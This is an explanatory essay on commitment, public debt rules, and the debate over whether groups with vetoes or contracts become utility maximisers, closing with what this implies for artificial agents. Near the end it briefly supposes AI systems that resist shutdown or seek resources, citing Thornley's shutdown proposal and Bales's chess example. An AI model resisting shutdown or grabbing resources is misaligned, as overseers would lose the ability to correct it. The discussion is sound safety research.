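In *Government Policy with Time Inconsistent Voters*, Bisin, Lizzeri and Yariv (2015) modelled present-biased people who know their weakness and try to protect themselves from it. These people live for three periods. In the first, they divide their wealth between assets they can spend in the second period and assets locked up until the third. In the second, they elect a government. The candidates care only about winning, and can promise each voter a transfer of borrowed money, which is repaid through taxes in the third period.

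Suppose each voter has 100 units of wealth, logarithmic utility and a beta of 0.7, and that assets and debt carry no interest. In the first period, voters want to spend 50 in each of the two later periods, so they lock up 50 until the third. In the second period, they would rather spend about 58.8 and leave 41.2 for the third. They cannot touch the locked-up money, so they vote for a candidate who will borrow 8.8 for each of them.

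If they foresee this, they lock up 58.8 and keep only 41.2, so that the transfer will bring their spending back to 50. But in the second period they again want to spend 58.8, and vote for a transfer of 17.6. Expecting more debt leads them to lock up more, which leads them to demand more debt later. Without a legal limit on borrowing, this continues until they have locked up everything. They then spend 58.8 and 41.2, as if they had never tried to commit themselves.

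A strict limit on debt would break the cycle. If the constitution allowed the government to borrow at most 30 per person, voters would lock up 80 and keep 20. The government would borrow the full 30, and everyone would spend 50 in each period as planned. The limit works as long as it is no higher than 50, the amount voters originally planned to spend in the second period.

The damage is greater when debt is wasteful. Suppose that collecting the taxes to repay 1 unit of debt destroys another 0.1 units. The next table compares this case with one that has no government, where people who have locked up their savings can borrow privately at a 10% fee.

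| Arrangement | Spending in the second period | Spending in the third period | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan they all made | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Nobody can lock up savings | 58.8 | 41.2 | 0 |
| Locked savings, with private borrowing | 56.5 | 43.5 | 0 |
| Locked savings, with unlimited public debt | 53.5 | 41.2 | 5.3 |

A person who borrows privately knows that locking up too much money will lead them to take out an expensive loan, so they keep enough available to avoid the loan and its fee. When the borrowing is done through public debt, a single voter's savings don't affect the election result. Each voter therefore locks up more to try to offset the transfer they expect, and together they create the demand for it. The voters free-ride on one another's restraint and spend less in both periods than they would have if each had dealt with temptation alone.

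Bisin and colleagues found that banning locked savings could therefore make people better off. In the example, the ban would raise spending in the second period from 53.5 to 58.8 and leave spending in the third unchanged. If people disliked uneven spending more than logarithmic utility implies, every voter would gain at every date. The finding conflicts with the usual advice to encourage retirement accounts that people cannot draw on early, though Bisin and colleagues warn that such a policy involves many other considerations. If debt were much more wasteful, with a loss of more than about 43% in this example, voters would not want any and would keep to their plan.

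In *Collective Self-Control*, Lizzeri and Yariv compare model economies in which people make collective decisions about commitment, consumption, both or neither. Welfare is highest when people decide either everything collectively or nothing, and which of these is better depends on how present bias is distributed among them. When the group decides only on consumption, nobody invests in commitment, plausibly because one person's costly precautions cannot change a collective decision.

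These are models, and the evidence that present bias causes public debt is indirect. Most laboratory studies of present bias involve delays of a few weeks, while elections are years apart. Bisin and colleagues reply that governments also respond to opinion polls, and that surveys have found similar preferences over longer periods, including one of about 1,000 people on when to improve water quality. They add that the bias could come from combining consistent groups that discount differently, as it did with Constantine and Patience, rather than from psychology. But there are other explanations for debt. The economist Pierre Yared attributes its long-run rise in rich countries to ageing populations, political polarisation and uncertainty about elections.

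### A savings plan that people were free to leave

Firms and universities also help people keep their resolutions. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson 2018) gives the examples of deadlines for doctoral students and bans on laptops in lectures. The bans stop students from distracting themselves as well as their neighbours. If distraction to neighbours were the only problem, laptop users could sit together in one part of the room.

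The economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed a pension plan that uses delay in the same way as a vote on a future rule. Employees agree now to save part of their future pay rises. Chicago Booth's *Save More Tomorrow* explains that each increase in saving starts with the first payslip after a rise, and that the increases stop at a preset maximum. Employees can leave at any time. Present bias has little effect on the decision to join because the extra saving starts later. Since that saving comes out of a rise, take-home pay need not fall.

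At the first firm to adopt the plan, 78% of the employees who were offered it joined, and 80% of those were still in it after the fourth pay rise. Thaler and Benartzi's own paper, *Save More Tomorrow*, reports that members' average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay in 40 months. Employees chose whether to join, so these figures do not show what the plan would do for people who turned it down. They also do not show whether members saved less or borrowed more elsewhere.

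The plan succeeded without binding anyone, probably because leaving takes effort. If Clara's employer had enrolled her in a pension, she would probably never have filled in the form to leave. Economists have found the same inertia when firms enrol employees automatically. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* reports that automatic enrolment at one large American company raised participation among recent recruits from 37% to 86%. A weakly held preference can therefore keep a group in a plan or stop it from starting one, depending on whether the employer enrols people who do nothing.

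But saving for retirement is an easy case, because each person benefits from their own saving. If employees could leave a plan that paid for flood defences, those who left would keep their money and still be protected.

### Majorities that repeal their own rules

Voters can also repeal a rule they have passed. In the earlier example, they approved a project that would repay everyone's contribution plus 25%, because it would not start until later. On the day it starts, each voter compares a contribution of 1 with a benefit they value at 0.875, so a majority would vote to repeal it. They would rather postpone it for a year than repeal it, and a year later they would want to postpone it again.

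Voters would not repeal the better project, because on the day it starts its benefits still seem worth 3.5. But they would have passed it without a delay. So if repeal costs nothing, delaying the start helps to pass only rules that voters will later want to repeal.

*Public debt rule breaking by time-inconsistent voters* (Arawatari and Ono, 2020) raises this objection against debt limits. It extends the model of Bisin and colleagues so that a government can exceed its limit but faces a penalty, such as damage to the country's reputation. In the example with 100 units of wealth, if each unit borrowed above the limit costs an extra 0.2 to repay, on top of the 0.1 that taxation wastes, the total cost is 1.3 per unit. Voters with a beta of 0.8 would then respect a total ban on borrowing, because 0.8 × 1.3 is 1.04, which is more than the 1 unit borrowed, while voters with a beta of 0.7 would break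 it, because 0.7 × 1.3 is 0.91.

In the first period, voters who foresee this will set a rule they expect to keep. Voters with a beta of 0.8 will ban debt. For voters with a beta of 0.7, the lowest limit they would later respect is about 50, or half their wealth. Arawatari and Ono suggest that such a sharp divide could help explain why similar countries have very different debt rules. If they are right, societies with a lower beta are less able to keep strict rules, even though they need them more.

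Their examples show how often governments break or change fiscal rules:

- In 1997 the United Kingdom adopted a limit on public debt of 40% of national income, but began to slip after 2002.
- Members of the euro area met the 3% limit on budget deficits only 60% of the time in the currency's first thirteen years.
- The United States had raised its debt ceiling 78 times between 1960 and 2019.
- Japan postponed its target for a primary budget surplus from 2020 to 2025.

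Not every change of this kind is a lapse. The American debt ceiling limits borrowing for spending that Congress has already approved, and a government may have good reason to borrow in a recession or a war. A rule that prevents lapses may also keep a government from responding to an emergency. Given this trade-off, Halac and Yared (2014), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks*, study how much freedom a present-biased government should leave itself.

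Constitutions are often designed to protect rules by requiring a larger majority to change them. This helps when only some voters are tempted to repeal a rule. If everybody is tempted, even a unanimity requirement would not protect the rule, because everybody would vote to repeal it on the day the contributions were due.

Delaying repeal works better. Suppose the constitution requires a year to pass between a vote to repeal the rule and the repeal taking effect. Voters on the day the project starts must then contribute this year whatever they decide, so they are choosing only whether to contribute next year. Beta cancels out again, so they vote to keep the rule. The group carries out its plan, even though every member would rather not contribute that day.

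A delay protects the rule only if the same majority can't abolish the delay at once. A court, a foreign creditor or someone else whom voters can't immediately overrule has to enforce it. Present-biased voters might also choose a leader more patient than themselves, as they can in a model by Jisoo Hwang and Johanna Mollerstrom that Bisin and colleagues describe. Whoever has the power to enforce the rule must either not feel the temptation to break it or be unable to profit from doing so, and voters must choose them, or agree to obey them, before the money is due.

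## Contracts between members and the dispute over incomplete preferences

People can also bind themselves by contract, without passing a law. AI researchers have argued over whether contracts would turn a group into a utility maximiser even if its members, like traders in a market, act only when they all agree.

### Groups in which everyone has a veto

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth argued that a group of maximisers can be impossible to exploit without being a maximiser itself. One of his examples is a committee of two that changes its pizza only if both members agree. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. The committee will not swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one.

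The committee has incomplete preferences, meaning it neither ranks one pizza above the other nor treats them as equally good. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, illustrate the difference with someone who can't decide between bowling and a picnic, and then learns that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. If the two outings had been equally good, the higher fare would make bowling the better choice. But some people would still have no preference, and Bales and colleagues see nothing irrational in that.

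Wentworth thinks markets have incomplete preferences too. Traders never give their wealth to one another for nothing, so a market does not rank one distribution of wealth above another. The market's later purchases depend on who holds the wealth, and an outsider who sees only prices cannot observe who does.

Vetoes protect a group like this from money pumps, as they protect a government with two chambers. Wentworth also showed that for any preferences without cycles over a finite list of options, some committee of maximisers with vetoes has exactly those preferences. But vetoes protect the group only if each member's own ranking stays fixed. A trader could exploit two people with the same present bias as easily as one, because both would consent to every swap.

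### The pizza contract

Wentworth later changed his mind. Another AI researcher, Nate Soares, had objected that members who can sign contracts don't have to accept a system of vetoes. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) develops the objection with an example in which its authors, John and David, share a pizza. These are their utilities and their sum.

| | John | David | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
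| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two people sharing a pizza change it only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either, so as a pair they don't rank anchovy against the other two. No utility function fits the pair's preferences. If unranked pizzas had equal utility, mushroom would equal anchovy and anchovy would equal pepperoni. Mushroom would then equal pepperoni, which contradicts their shared preference for pepperoni.

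Suppose that half the time John and David have a mushroom pizza and a trader offers to swap it for anchovy. The other half of the time, they have anchovy and the trader offers pepperoni. John vetoes the first trade and David vetoes the second, unless they have agreed to waive their vetoes.

| | If they start with mushroom | If they start with anchovy | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
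| Both keep their vetoes | Mushroom | Anchovy | 1.5 | 2 |
| Both waive them | Anchovy | Pepperoni | 2 | 2.5 |
| Only John waives his | Anchovy | Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Only David waives his | Mushroom | Pepperoni | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Before the two members know which pizza they will have, both would gain from a contract in which each waives his veto. Under that contract, the pair ranks the pizzas in order of the members' total utility, so it has become a maximiser of the kind Harsanyi described.

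Without a contract, the pair gives up a better set of chances, but its vetoes do not cause a sure loss. If the pair starts with mushroom, John does better with the vetoes than with the contract, and if it starts with anchovy, David does.

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent with incomplete preferences must want such a contract. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, by Francis and Gustafsson, argues that an agent must prefer one gamble to another if it offers outcomes the agent prefers with the same probabilities. The contract replaces a half chance of mushroom with a half chance of pepperoni and leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged, so on this view the pair should want it. Francis and Gustafsson reject a rival view, on which an agent may keep any gamble that is guaranteed not to turn out worse by its own ranking. On that view, the pair may keep its vetoes. John and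 David can sign without settling the dispute, because each has complete preferences and expects to gain.

### Drawing lots

The simple contract fails if one kind of offer is much more common. If the pair starts with mushroom only a fifth of the time, David averages 2.6 with the vetoes but 2.2 if both waive them, so he would refuse to sign.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having the parties draw lots when they sign. John waives his veto whatever the draw, and David waives his only if he draws a ticket that has a 1 in 4 chance of coming up. The pair still ends up with anchovy 80% of the time, but gets pepperoni instead of mushroom the other 20%. Each gains 0.2 on average.

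The general argument uses any three options, here mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy, where the group prefers the second to the first but cannot rank the third against either. Letting the group move from mushroom to anchovy makes anchovy more likely, and letting it move from anchovy to pepperoni makes anchovy less likely. The two moves can be given probabilities that leave the chance of anchovy unchanged, so the only effect is to make pepperoni more likely and mushroom less likely.

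Wentworth and Lorell also prove that if a group's preferences contain no such set of three options, some utility function fits them. If David's ticket loses, for example, the pair still won't swap anchovy for pepperoni or the reverse, but ranks both above mushroom, so we can give anchovy and pepperoni the same utility. Members therefore have a reason to keep signing contracts until the group is a maximiser, although which maximiser it becomes may depend on the draw.

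They must also agree on the odds. In this example, both gain if David's chance of having to waive his veto is anywhere between 1/8 and 1/2, but John wants it as high as possible and David wants it low. Wentworth and Lorell concede that the bargaining could break down.

They list other problems with the argument:

- John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. People who looked ahead while trading might accept a pizza they dislike because they expect to exchange it for a better one.
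- The value of a pizza would then depend on the time and on the latest news. If many vegetarians want to swap sausage for mushroom, a mushroom pizza is valuable until the vegetarians go home. The contract would have to specify a policy for changing circumstances instead of a fixed ranking.
- The parties may disagree about which offers are likely, in which case no odds may suit them both.

### Whether incompleteness is to blame

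The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed designing artificial agents with incomplete preferences so that they would not resist shutdown. The contract argument threatens this proposal because such agents might have a reason to complete their preferences. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley argues that money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions, and that the argument for completeness depends on one that is probably false. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, he argues that John and David's loss comes from their decision rule, not their incomplete preferences.

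When an agent cannot rank two options, its incomplete preferences do not determine what it does, so it needs a further rule. If the rule lets it pick either, it is open to the money pump that Bales and colleagues describe. Someone with a bowling ticket could swap it for a picnic, pay ten cents for a slightly better picnic, swap that for the bowling ticket, and repeat until their money ran out. The veto rule prevents this because the agent never swaps without a strict preference. But the agent also misses gains that take two steps to reach. If the pair has mushroom and knows that a trader will offer anchovy and then pepperoni, it refuses the anchovy and never gets the pepperoni that both members prefer.

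Thornley's alternative, the Caprice Rule, applies to whole sequences of trades. The agent rules out any sequence if another available sequence is at least as good by all of the agent's utility functions and better by at least one. It then picks arbitrarily among the rest. In the two-step case, it rules out keeping the mushroom pizza and ends up with anchovy or pepperoni.

The rule also works when the pair starts with mushroom half the time and anchovy the other half. Keeping both vetoes gives the two members averages of 1.5 and 2, while waiving both gives them 2 and 2.5, so the rule excludes keeping both. It allows the other three plans in the table, and the pair can choose any of them without ranking anchovy against mushroom or pepperoni.

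This answer works better for a single agent with two concerns than for two people. In each of the three plans the rule allows, John or David gives up a veto that he will later want to use. A group that follows the rule can avoid the loss without becoming a maximiser, but its members still need some agreement.

### Petersen's theorems

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proves results of this kind for decision problems of any finite size. Petersen starts from a rule for single choices that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. The agent discards every option it ranks below another, then any remaining option it considers exactly as good as one it has discarded. Petersen extends this rule to plans. At each step, the agent may follow any plan that survives Bradley's rule, unless it earlier ranked that plan below another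 surviving plan.

Petersen proved that an agent following this rule never carries out a plan that it ranks below another available plan. The agent's preferences need not be complete or even transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The result also holds under uncertainty, but if the agent plans forward instead of working back from the end, the probabilities of events must not depend on what it plans to do after them.

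The agent might still end up acting as if its preferences were complete, because each choice limits the later ones. Petersen calls this trammelling and argues that it does not happen when the agent knows what choices it will face. He gives the example of a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it chose the hay arbitrarily and might choose the water next time.

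Some trammelling can occur if the agent keeps discovering choices it had not imagined, but Petersen limits how much. Suppose the options divide into classes such that the agent can rank any two options in the same class but none in different classes. Then it always chooses arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are classes. This limit applies to a menu of only mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy, but not to John and David's full menu. They can rank cheese against both mushroom and anchovy but cannot rank mushroom against anchovy, so the five pizzas do not divide into such classes.

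### Replies about larger environments

Wentworth replied to Thornley that an agent rarely knows in advance which trades it will be offered. When someone offers John and David anchovy for their mushroom pizza, they don't know whether an offer of pepperoni will follow. He suspected that the small examples work only because they assume that most trades will never come up.

Thornley answered that the agent can treat accepting anchovy as a gamble on a later offer. If it prefers the gamble to mushroom, it accepts, and if it has no preference, neither choice is a mistake. Petersen noted that his theorems do not depend on the number of choices or the probabilities. His point seems to answer the claim that the results hold only in small examples, but it does not settle what an agent should do when it cannot rank the gamble against what it has.

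A commenter thought the agent should take such a gamble if it sometimes turns out better and never turns out worse. Bales and colleagues find a principle of this kind at least as plausible as the standard one, which requires the gamble always to turn out at least as well. Thornley objected that the principle produces a cycle. Suppose again that someone can't rank bowling against a picnic, even if one of them costs ten cents more. By the commenter's principle, they must prefer:

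- the picnic to a coin toss between a dearer picnic and cheaper bowling,
- that toss to bowling,
- bowling to a toss between dearer bowling and a cheaper picnic,
- that toss to the picnic.

At each step, one side of the coin gives a clearly better result and the other gives one that the person can't rank. The commenter argued that this isn't a real cycle, because a side of the coin that favours one option in one comparison favours another in the next.

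Wentworth replied to Petersen that the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves like an agent with complete preferences. The pizza pair fits this description. Waiving both vetoes looks like maximising the sum, waiving only John's looks like following David's ranking, and waiving only David's looks like following John's. Petersen answered that an agent which picks one option today may pick another if it faces the same choice afresh, which no strict preference would explain.

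Both sides may be right about predicting a group's choices. A utility function cannot predict which permitted plan the group will adopt. Once the group has adopted a plan, a utility function may predict its choices well, but only until the plan ends.

### When the parties are weak-willed

The contract argument assumes that people keep their contracts. Once David has an anchovy pizza, he loses one unit of utility by letting John exchange it for pepperoni, and John likewise loses one unit by letting David exchange a mushroom pizza for pepperoni. Whichever pizza they start with, one of them would do better that evening by breaking the contract.

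Each of the savers in the earlier examples would cause trouble for these contracts. Clara would never sign, because an average gain of half a unit isn't worth an hour of paperwork. Ben would sign on Monday and decide on Friday that the deal was bad. Ana would use her veto even though she thought she ought to keep her word.

If both parties are equally unreliable, the contract is still worth having. If each keeps his promise at random half the time, each gains 0.25 on average, which is half the benefit of the full contract. But if John always keeps his promise and David keeps his only a quarter of the time, David averages about 2.9 and John averages 1.25, which is less than the 1.5 John had with the vetoes. If John foresaw this, he would not sign, so one member's weak will can deprive both of the gain.

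Repeated dealing gives them some protection against broken contracts. Suppose they share a pizza regularly and agree to return to vetoes permanently if either breaks the contract. With a discount factor of 0.75 from one pizza to the next, the future gains are worth 0.5 × (0.75 + 0.75² + …) = 1.5 to David today. That is more than the 1 unit he would gain by refusing the pepperoni, so he keeps his promise. If he also has a beta of 0.6, the future gains are worth only 0.9, and he breaks it.

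They could agree on a penalty instead. If David has a beta of 0.6 and the penalty comes later, it must be worth more than about 1.67 units to outweigh a temptation of 1, even without any other discounting. Someone also has to collect it, and John may be too weak-willed to bother or may forgive David in return for leniency later. An enforcer who doesn't share the temptation would help, as with laws that a tempted majority can repeal. A veto needs no enforcer, since each member only has to refuse something he doesn't want. A group of weak-willed people may therefore keep its vetoes, and its incomplete preferences, even when every member can see what a contract would offer.

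### "Why aren't you rich yet?"

Most economists deny that real markets have a representative agent. Wentworth and Lorell argue that if there is none, traders must be missing contracts that would benefit all of them, and anyone who arranged those contracts could take a share of the gains. They ask why these economists haven't already become rich by doing so.

The challenge has some merit. In the earlier example, Ana and Dan each had 30 units of money. Ana wanted 16 coffees before she bought any tea, Dan wanted 16 teas before he bought any coffee, and no utility function fitted their total purchases. Suppose there is an equal chance that coffee costs 2 and tea costs 1, or that coffee costs 1 and tea costs 2. Before they know the prices, Ana and Dan could agree that whoever's favourite drink is more expensive will receive 14 units of money from the other.

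| Total purchases | Coffee costs 2, tea costs 1 | Coffee costs 1, tea costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the contract | 22 coffee, 16 tea | 16 coffee, 22 tea |
| With the contract | 16 coffee, 28 tea | 28 coffee, 16 tea |

With the contract, each of them always gets all 16 of their favourite drink, whereas without it they get only 15 when that drink is expensive. Each also gets more of the other drink on average, 6 instead of 3.5. Their total purchases are also no longer inconsistent. At either set of prices, the total they buy at the other set would cost 72, more than the 60 they have, so a single maximiser could have made both choices.

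But a broker has to find Ana and Dan, explain the deal, write it down and make the loser pay. If John and David would each pay a dollar for a unit of utility, their contract is worth 50 cents a pizza to each of them. A broker whose costs exceed a dollar a pizza can't profit from arranging it. Economists call such expenses transaction costs. Because of them, a market can have no representative agent even though nobody is missing a chance to profit. Weakness of will raises these costs because the broker must also stop the parties from backing out.

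Wentworth and Lorell expect most of the broker's work to be designing and marketing contracts whose benefits are obvious to laypeople. One commenter imagines an entrepreneur approaching residents of the San Francisco Bay Area who keep blocking one another's projects. Each resident would agree to give up their veto with some probability, which the entrepreneur would choose so that everyone expected to gain. But residents would have a reason to exaggerate how much they dislike a project, since that would get them better odds. Another commenter points to a theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which implies that people who privately know what a trade is worth to them cannot always make every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

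### Parties with different forecasts

Even strong-willed parties who face no transaction costs may not become a maximiser with fixed weights, because they may disagree about what will happen. Suppose John thinks there is an 80% chance that they will start with mushroom, and David thinks there is a 20% chance. Each then expects to be the one who gives way, so each expects to lose 0.4 if both waive their vetoes. Drawing lots doesn't help, because no odds are acceptable to both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets might make such a deal possible.

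Andrew Critch (2017), in *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what efficient bargains between such parties look like. A bargain is efficient if no other would be better for one party, by that party's own forecast, without being worse for the other. In general, such a bargain maximises a weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities at the time they sign, with each party using their own probabilities. Each party's expected utility is itself a sum over the possible sequences of events. After a sequence h, the group should therefore choose whatever maximises

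w₁P₁(h)E₁(h) + w₂P₂(h)E₂(h).

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights the parties agreed on at the start, P₁(h) and P₂(h) are the probabilities they gave to h in advance, and E₁(h) and E₂(h) are the utilities they now expect from the choice. Each party's weight is in effect multiplied by the probability they gave to what actually happened. If both parties made the same forecast, the ratio of their weights stays fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Otherwise, the party that gave h the higher probability gains relative weight.

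Suppose John and David start with equal weights and find they have a mushroom pizza. John's weight then becomes 0.8 and David's 0.2, so keeping the mushroom scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, while taking anchovy scores 1.4. If they start with anchovy instead, David's weight becomes 0.8 and John's 0.2, so keeping it scores 2.6, while taking pepperoni scores 2.2. They keep their pizza in both cases, so the efficient bargain gives the same results as the vetoes. No fixed weights could produce both choices, because John would need at least twice David's weight for them to keep the mushroom, and David would need at least twice John's for them to keep the anchovy.

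The shift can become extreme over many pizzas. Suppose John gives mushroom a 60% chance each time and David gives it 40%, and neither changes his forecast. Each mushroom pizza multiplies the ratio of John's weight to David's by 1.5, and each anchovy pizza divides it by 1.5. After seven mushroom pizzas and three anchovy, John has about five times David's weight. After sixty mushroom and forty anchovy, he has more than 3,000 times David's weight, and the pair effectively does whatever John wants.

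In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) present this as a generalisation of Harsanyi's theorem and demonstrate it with a simple artificial agent that serves two people. A group that follows such a bargain keeps to its original plan, like a couple that evaluates everything from the standpoint of its wedding day. But the group's ranking of pizzas depends on what it has seen, so a utility function over pizzas alone doesn't fit its choices. A utility function over both pizzas and the parties' forecasting records does fit them, and it passes the test of fit if the list of outcomes included those records from the start.

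Like the duellists, both parties accept the bargain partly because their forecasts conflict. Once the outcome is known, the party who forecast badly has little say left. If David is weak-willed, he will be most tempted to break the contract then, because going back to vetoes would restore his say over every pizza.

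## What capable but incoherent groups show about artificial agents

Companies, states and markets can do far more than any individual, and they have competed for centuries without becoming expected-utility maximisers. This is an obvious objection to the view of many writers on AI safety, who expect capable artificial agents to become maximisers even if nobody designs them that way. These writers argue that an agent that is not a maximiser wastes resources, so its developers, its competitors or the agent itself will remove the waste until only a maximiser is left.

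### The argument and the counterexample

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs the argument from the work of the AI researchers Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, though he adds that Yudkowsky's own views are more nuanced. In outline, it runs:

1. For each of the four axioms of expected-utility theory, a trader can lead an agent that violates it into a sure loss.
2. Advanced AI will not be open to such losses, because a great deal of effort will go into making it competent.
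3. Advanced AI will therefore satisfy the axioms and behave like an expected-utility maximiser.
4. Knowing this helps us predict what advanced AI will do.

Bales thinks the argument fails, partly because of a counterexample that he credits to Phil Trammell. In full, the counterexample runs:

1. Companies and states are highly capable.
2. They face competition that punishes bad decisions.
3. Even so, their choices fit no utility function, and a trader could lead some of them into sure losses.
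4. Capability and competition therefore do not always produce a maximiser, so we should not assume that they will do so in AI.

Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles like the town council's. A democracy can also cycle over time if one government prefers X to Y, the next prefers Y to Z and a third prefers Z to X. Bales infers that such cycles do little harm in practice, or that the benefits of voting outweigh the harm. He offers this only as grounds for suspicion.

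### How good the evidence from groups is

Large companies and states are clearly capable, but Bales doesn't give enough support for the claim that they fit no utility function. He shows that a board could have cyclic preferences but doesn't show that this happens often. Cycles may be uncommon, especially among directors who disagree only about how much to spend. The evidence is better for households, because the couples Browning and Chiappori studied failed a test that any single maximiser would pass.

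Markets are a different kind of counterexample. The need for each trader's consent protects a market from money pumps, even when its combined purchases fit no utility function. This suggests that an agent can be safe from sure losses without being a utility maximiser, although some philosophers deny that a rational agent could have incomplete preferences, as a market does.

Defenders of the argument can reply that groups do waste resources and are under pressure to stop. The farms wasted money on larger pumps, and the voters wasted some of their wealth on public debt. Groups also adopt rules against such losses, including debt limits and bans on reopening a question within the year. Today's companies and states might then be partway through a process that AI could complete much faster.

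This reply is right about the pressure, but the rules that groups adopt rarely turn them into maximisers. A ban on reopening questions stops the architect from collecting his fees, but the council's majority preferences are still cyclic. Groups tend to choose the easiest way to stop the losses they actually suffer.

The step from groups to AI is the most doubtful part of the argument. A board puts up with possible cycles in its preferences because, by Arrow's theorem, ruling them out might require making one director a dictator, which the other directors would refuse. A developer who trains a single artificial agent has no directors to satisfy. The developer can also copy a successful model exactly and discard the others, while a well-run company's way of making decisions is harder to copy. But an agent that serves several people, or has several goals of its own, faces the board's problem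 again. Groups therefore show that incoherence can survive competition when removing it requires a large sacrifice, but it remains unclear how large that sacrifice would be for an artificial agent.

### What an artificial agent would gain

Bales points out that no one has found a money pump for the continuity axiom. Suppose an agent would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and the same to avoid a one-in-a-million risk or any smaller one. This violates continuity, but the agent lowers its risk each time it pays, so it suffers no sure loss. An AI that gave infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people would behave this way. Researchers could drop the axiom and use a more permissive model, but they could then predict less about what the AI will do.

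He also thinks that immunity to money pumps matters less than it seems. Suppose an AI has cyclic preferences about a rare mineral. To exploit it, a trader has to know about the cycle, want to profit from it and have some of the mineral to sell. People could also take advantage of the AI by lying to it, threatening it or knowing more about the stock market, and satisfying the axioms wouldn't protect it from any of these.

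How coherent an agent needs to be therefore depends on who might exploit it. A company loses nothing through a preference cycle that no competitor can detect, but it might lose a great deal to a trader who could predict every director's vote. On Yudkowsky's version of the argument, an AI that removes only the inconsistencies humans could exploit will look like a maximiser to us, even though a more capable agent could still exploit it. Bales adds that an adversary who could read an AI's source code might find new ways to exploit it. The pressure on an AI to be coherent may therefore grow as the agents around it become more capable.

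The effort spent removing an AI's inconsistencies could instead go into teaching it about finance, which might protect it better. No computer could maximise exactly if the agent distinguished enough possible states of the world, and a world described by 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion states. An agent can avoid this problem by describing the world more crudely or by approximating, and Bales accepts that a good approximation would save much of the argument.

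It's also unclear whether an incoherent agent has any reason of its own to change. By the coffee drinker's own preferences, each of her three exchanges was worth more than its fee, even though an onlooker would say she wasted the money. She can call the result a loss only if she trusts her preference for more money over less and gives up one of her preferences among cups, and those preferences give her no basis for choosing which one to give up.

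Suppose an agent values a cup of coffee at exactly one unit of money and also at exactly two. It would consider it fair to trade two units for the coffee and then the coffee for one unit. Enough such trades can take it from any amount of money to any other. If it judges by these trades, it has no more reason to become more coherent than to become less coherent.

People seem to correct inconsistencies when they notice them, but money pumps alone do not explain why. An agent with one small cycle in its preferences has a reason to remove it, because the money it loses could have served its other aims. A thoroughly incoherent agent has less reason to do so, because it may have no stable aims for the money to serve.

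Bales gives a related example about an AI that designs its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C instead. It would then pay to exchange C for A. By the first AI's standards, the successor would have spent money to get something worse, so the first AI has a reason not to build it. The example assumes that the AI cares about what happens regardless of which agent causes it.

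Bales concludes that the pressure will probably push AI closer to maximising than it would otherwise be, especially in situations it meets often or where exploitation is a serious risk. We can predict little from this until we know what the AI would maximise, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. An AI that gained one unit of utility for every chess game won, anywhere and at any time, might well seek resources and resist being switched off. But that prediction depends mostly on an assumption about the AI's goal, which the axioms don't provide.

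### The case against strong coherence

The pseudonymous writer DragonGod argues in the forum post *Contra “Strong Coherence”* that strong coherence may be an unnatural form for intelligence to take. An agent is strongly coherent if it always picks the action with the highest expected value for one fixed utility function over states of the world. No human or other animal does this, and DragonGod asks those who expect it of AI to explain why.

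The post's main evidence comes from evolution, which selected animals for leaving descendants. Mammals came to value play, friendship and safety for their own sake instead of pursuing that single goal, and each of these values affects their behaviour more in some situations than in others. The post draws on the "shard theory" of the researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, and describes values as context-dependent influences on decisions. An agent with such values resembles a parliament in which a different coalition wins each vote. The post argues that this agent would not choose to become a maximiser of something simple, because it would lose much of what it cares about. DragonGod calls this low-confidence speculation.

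One commenter answers that agents of this kind could leave themselves unchanged and still build maximisers. A parliament that cannot keep to a plan may already do something similar when it sets up a central bank and gives it an inflation target. DragonGod replies that training is the only way we know to make sophisticated AI, and that it does not produce maximisers. The commenter thinks this gives no lasting protection, since a designer could always put a capable system inside a loop that scores each plan against a fixed goal and carries out the best one. This might be inefficient at first, but nothing seems to rule it out in principle.

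Another commenter argues that the absence of maximisers in nature proves little, because humans may be the first species able to build one. A third takes a middle position, that an agent's different values gradually stop interfering with one another without merging into a single utility function. This is closest to what groups do when they adopt rules to prevent their worst losses, though groups may be a poor guide to trained machines.

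### Ranking companies, people and machines

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) tried to test whether more intelligent agents are more coherent. He surveyed 14 acquaintances, who had all studied for doctorates, and described the survey in a blog post on what he called the hot mess theory. Some of the acquaintances listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and institutions. Five ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence. He asked those ranking coherence to consider, among other things, how well one fixed utility function would explain each entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself.

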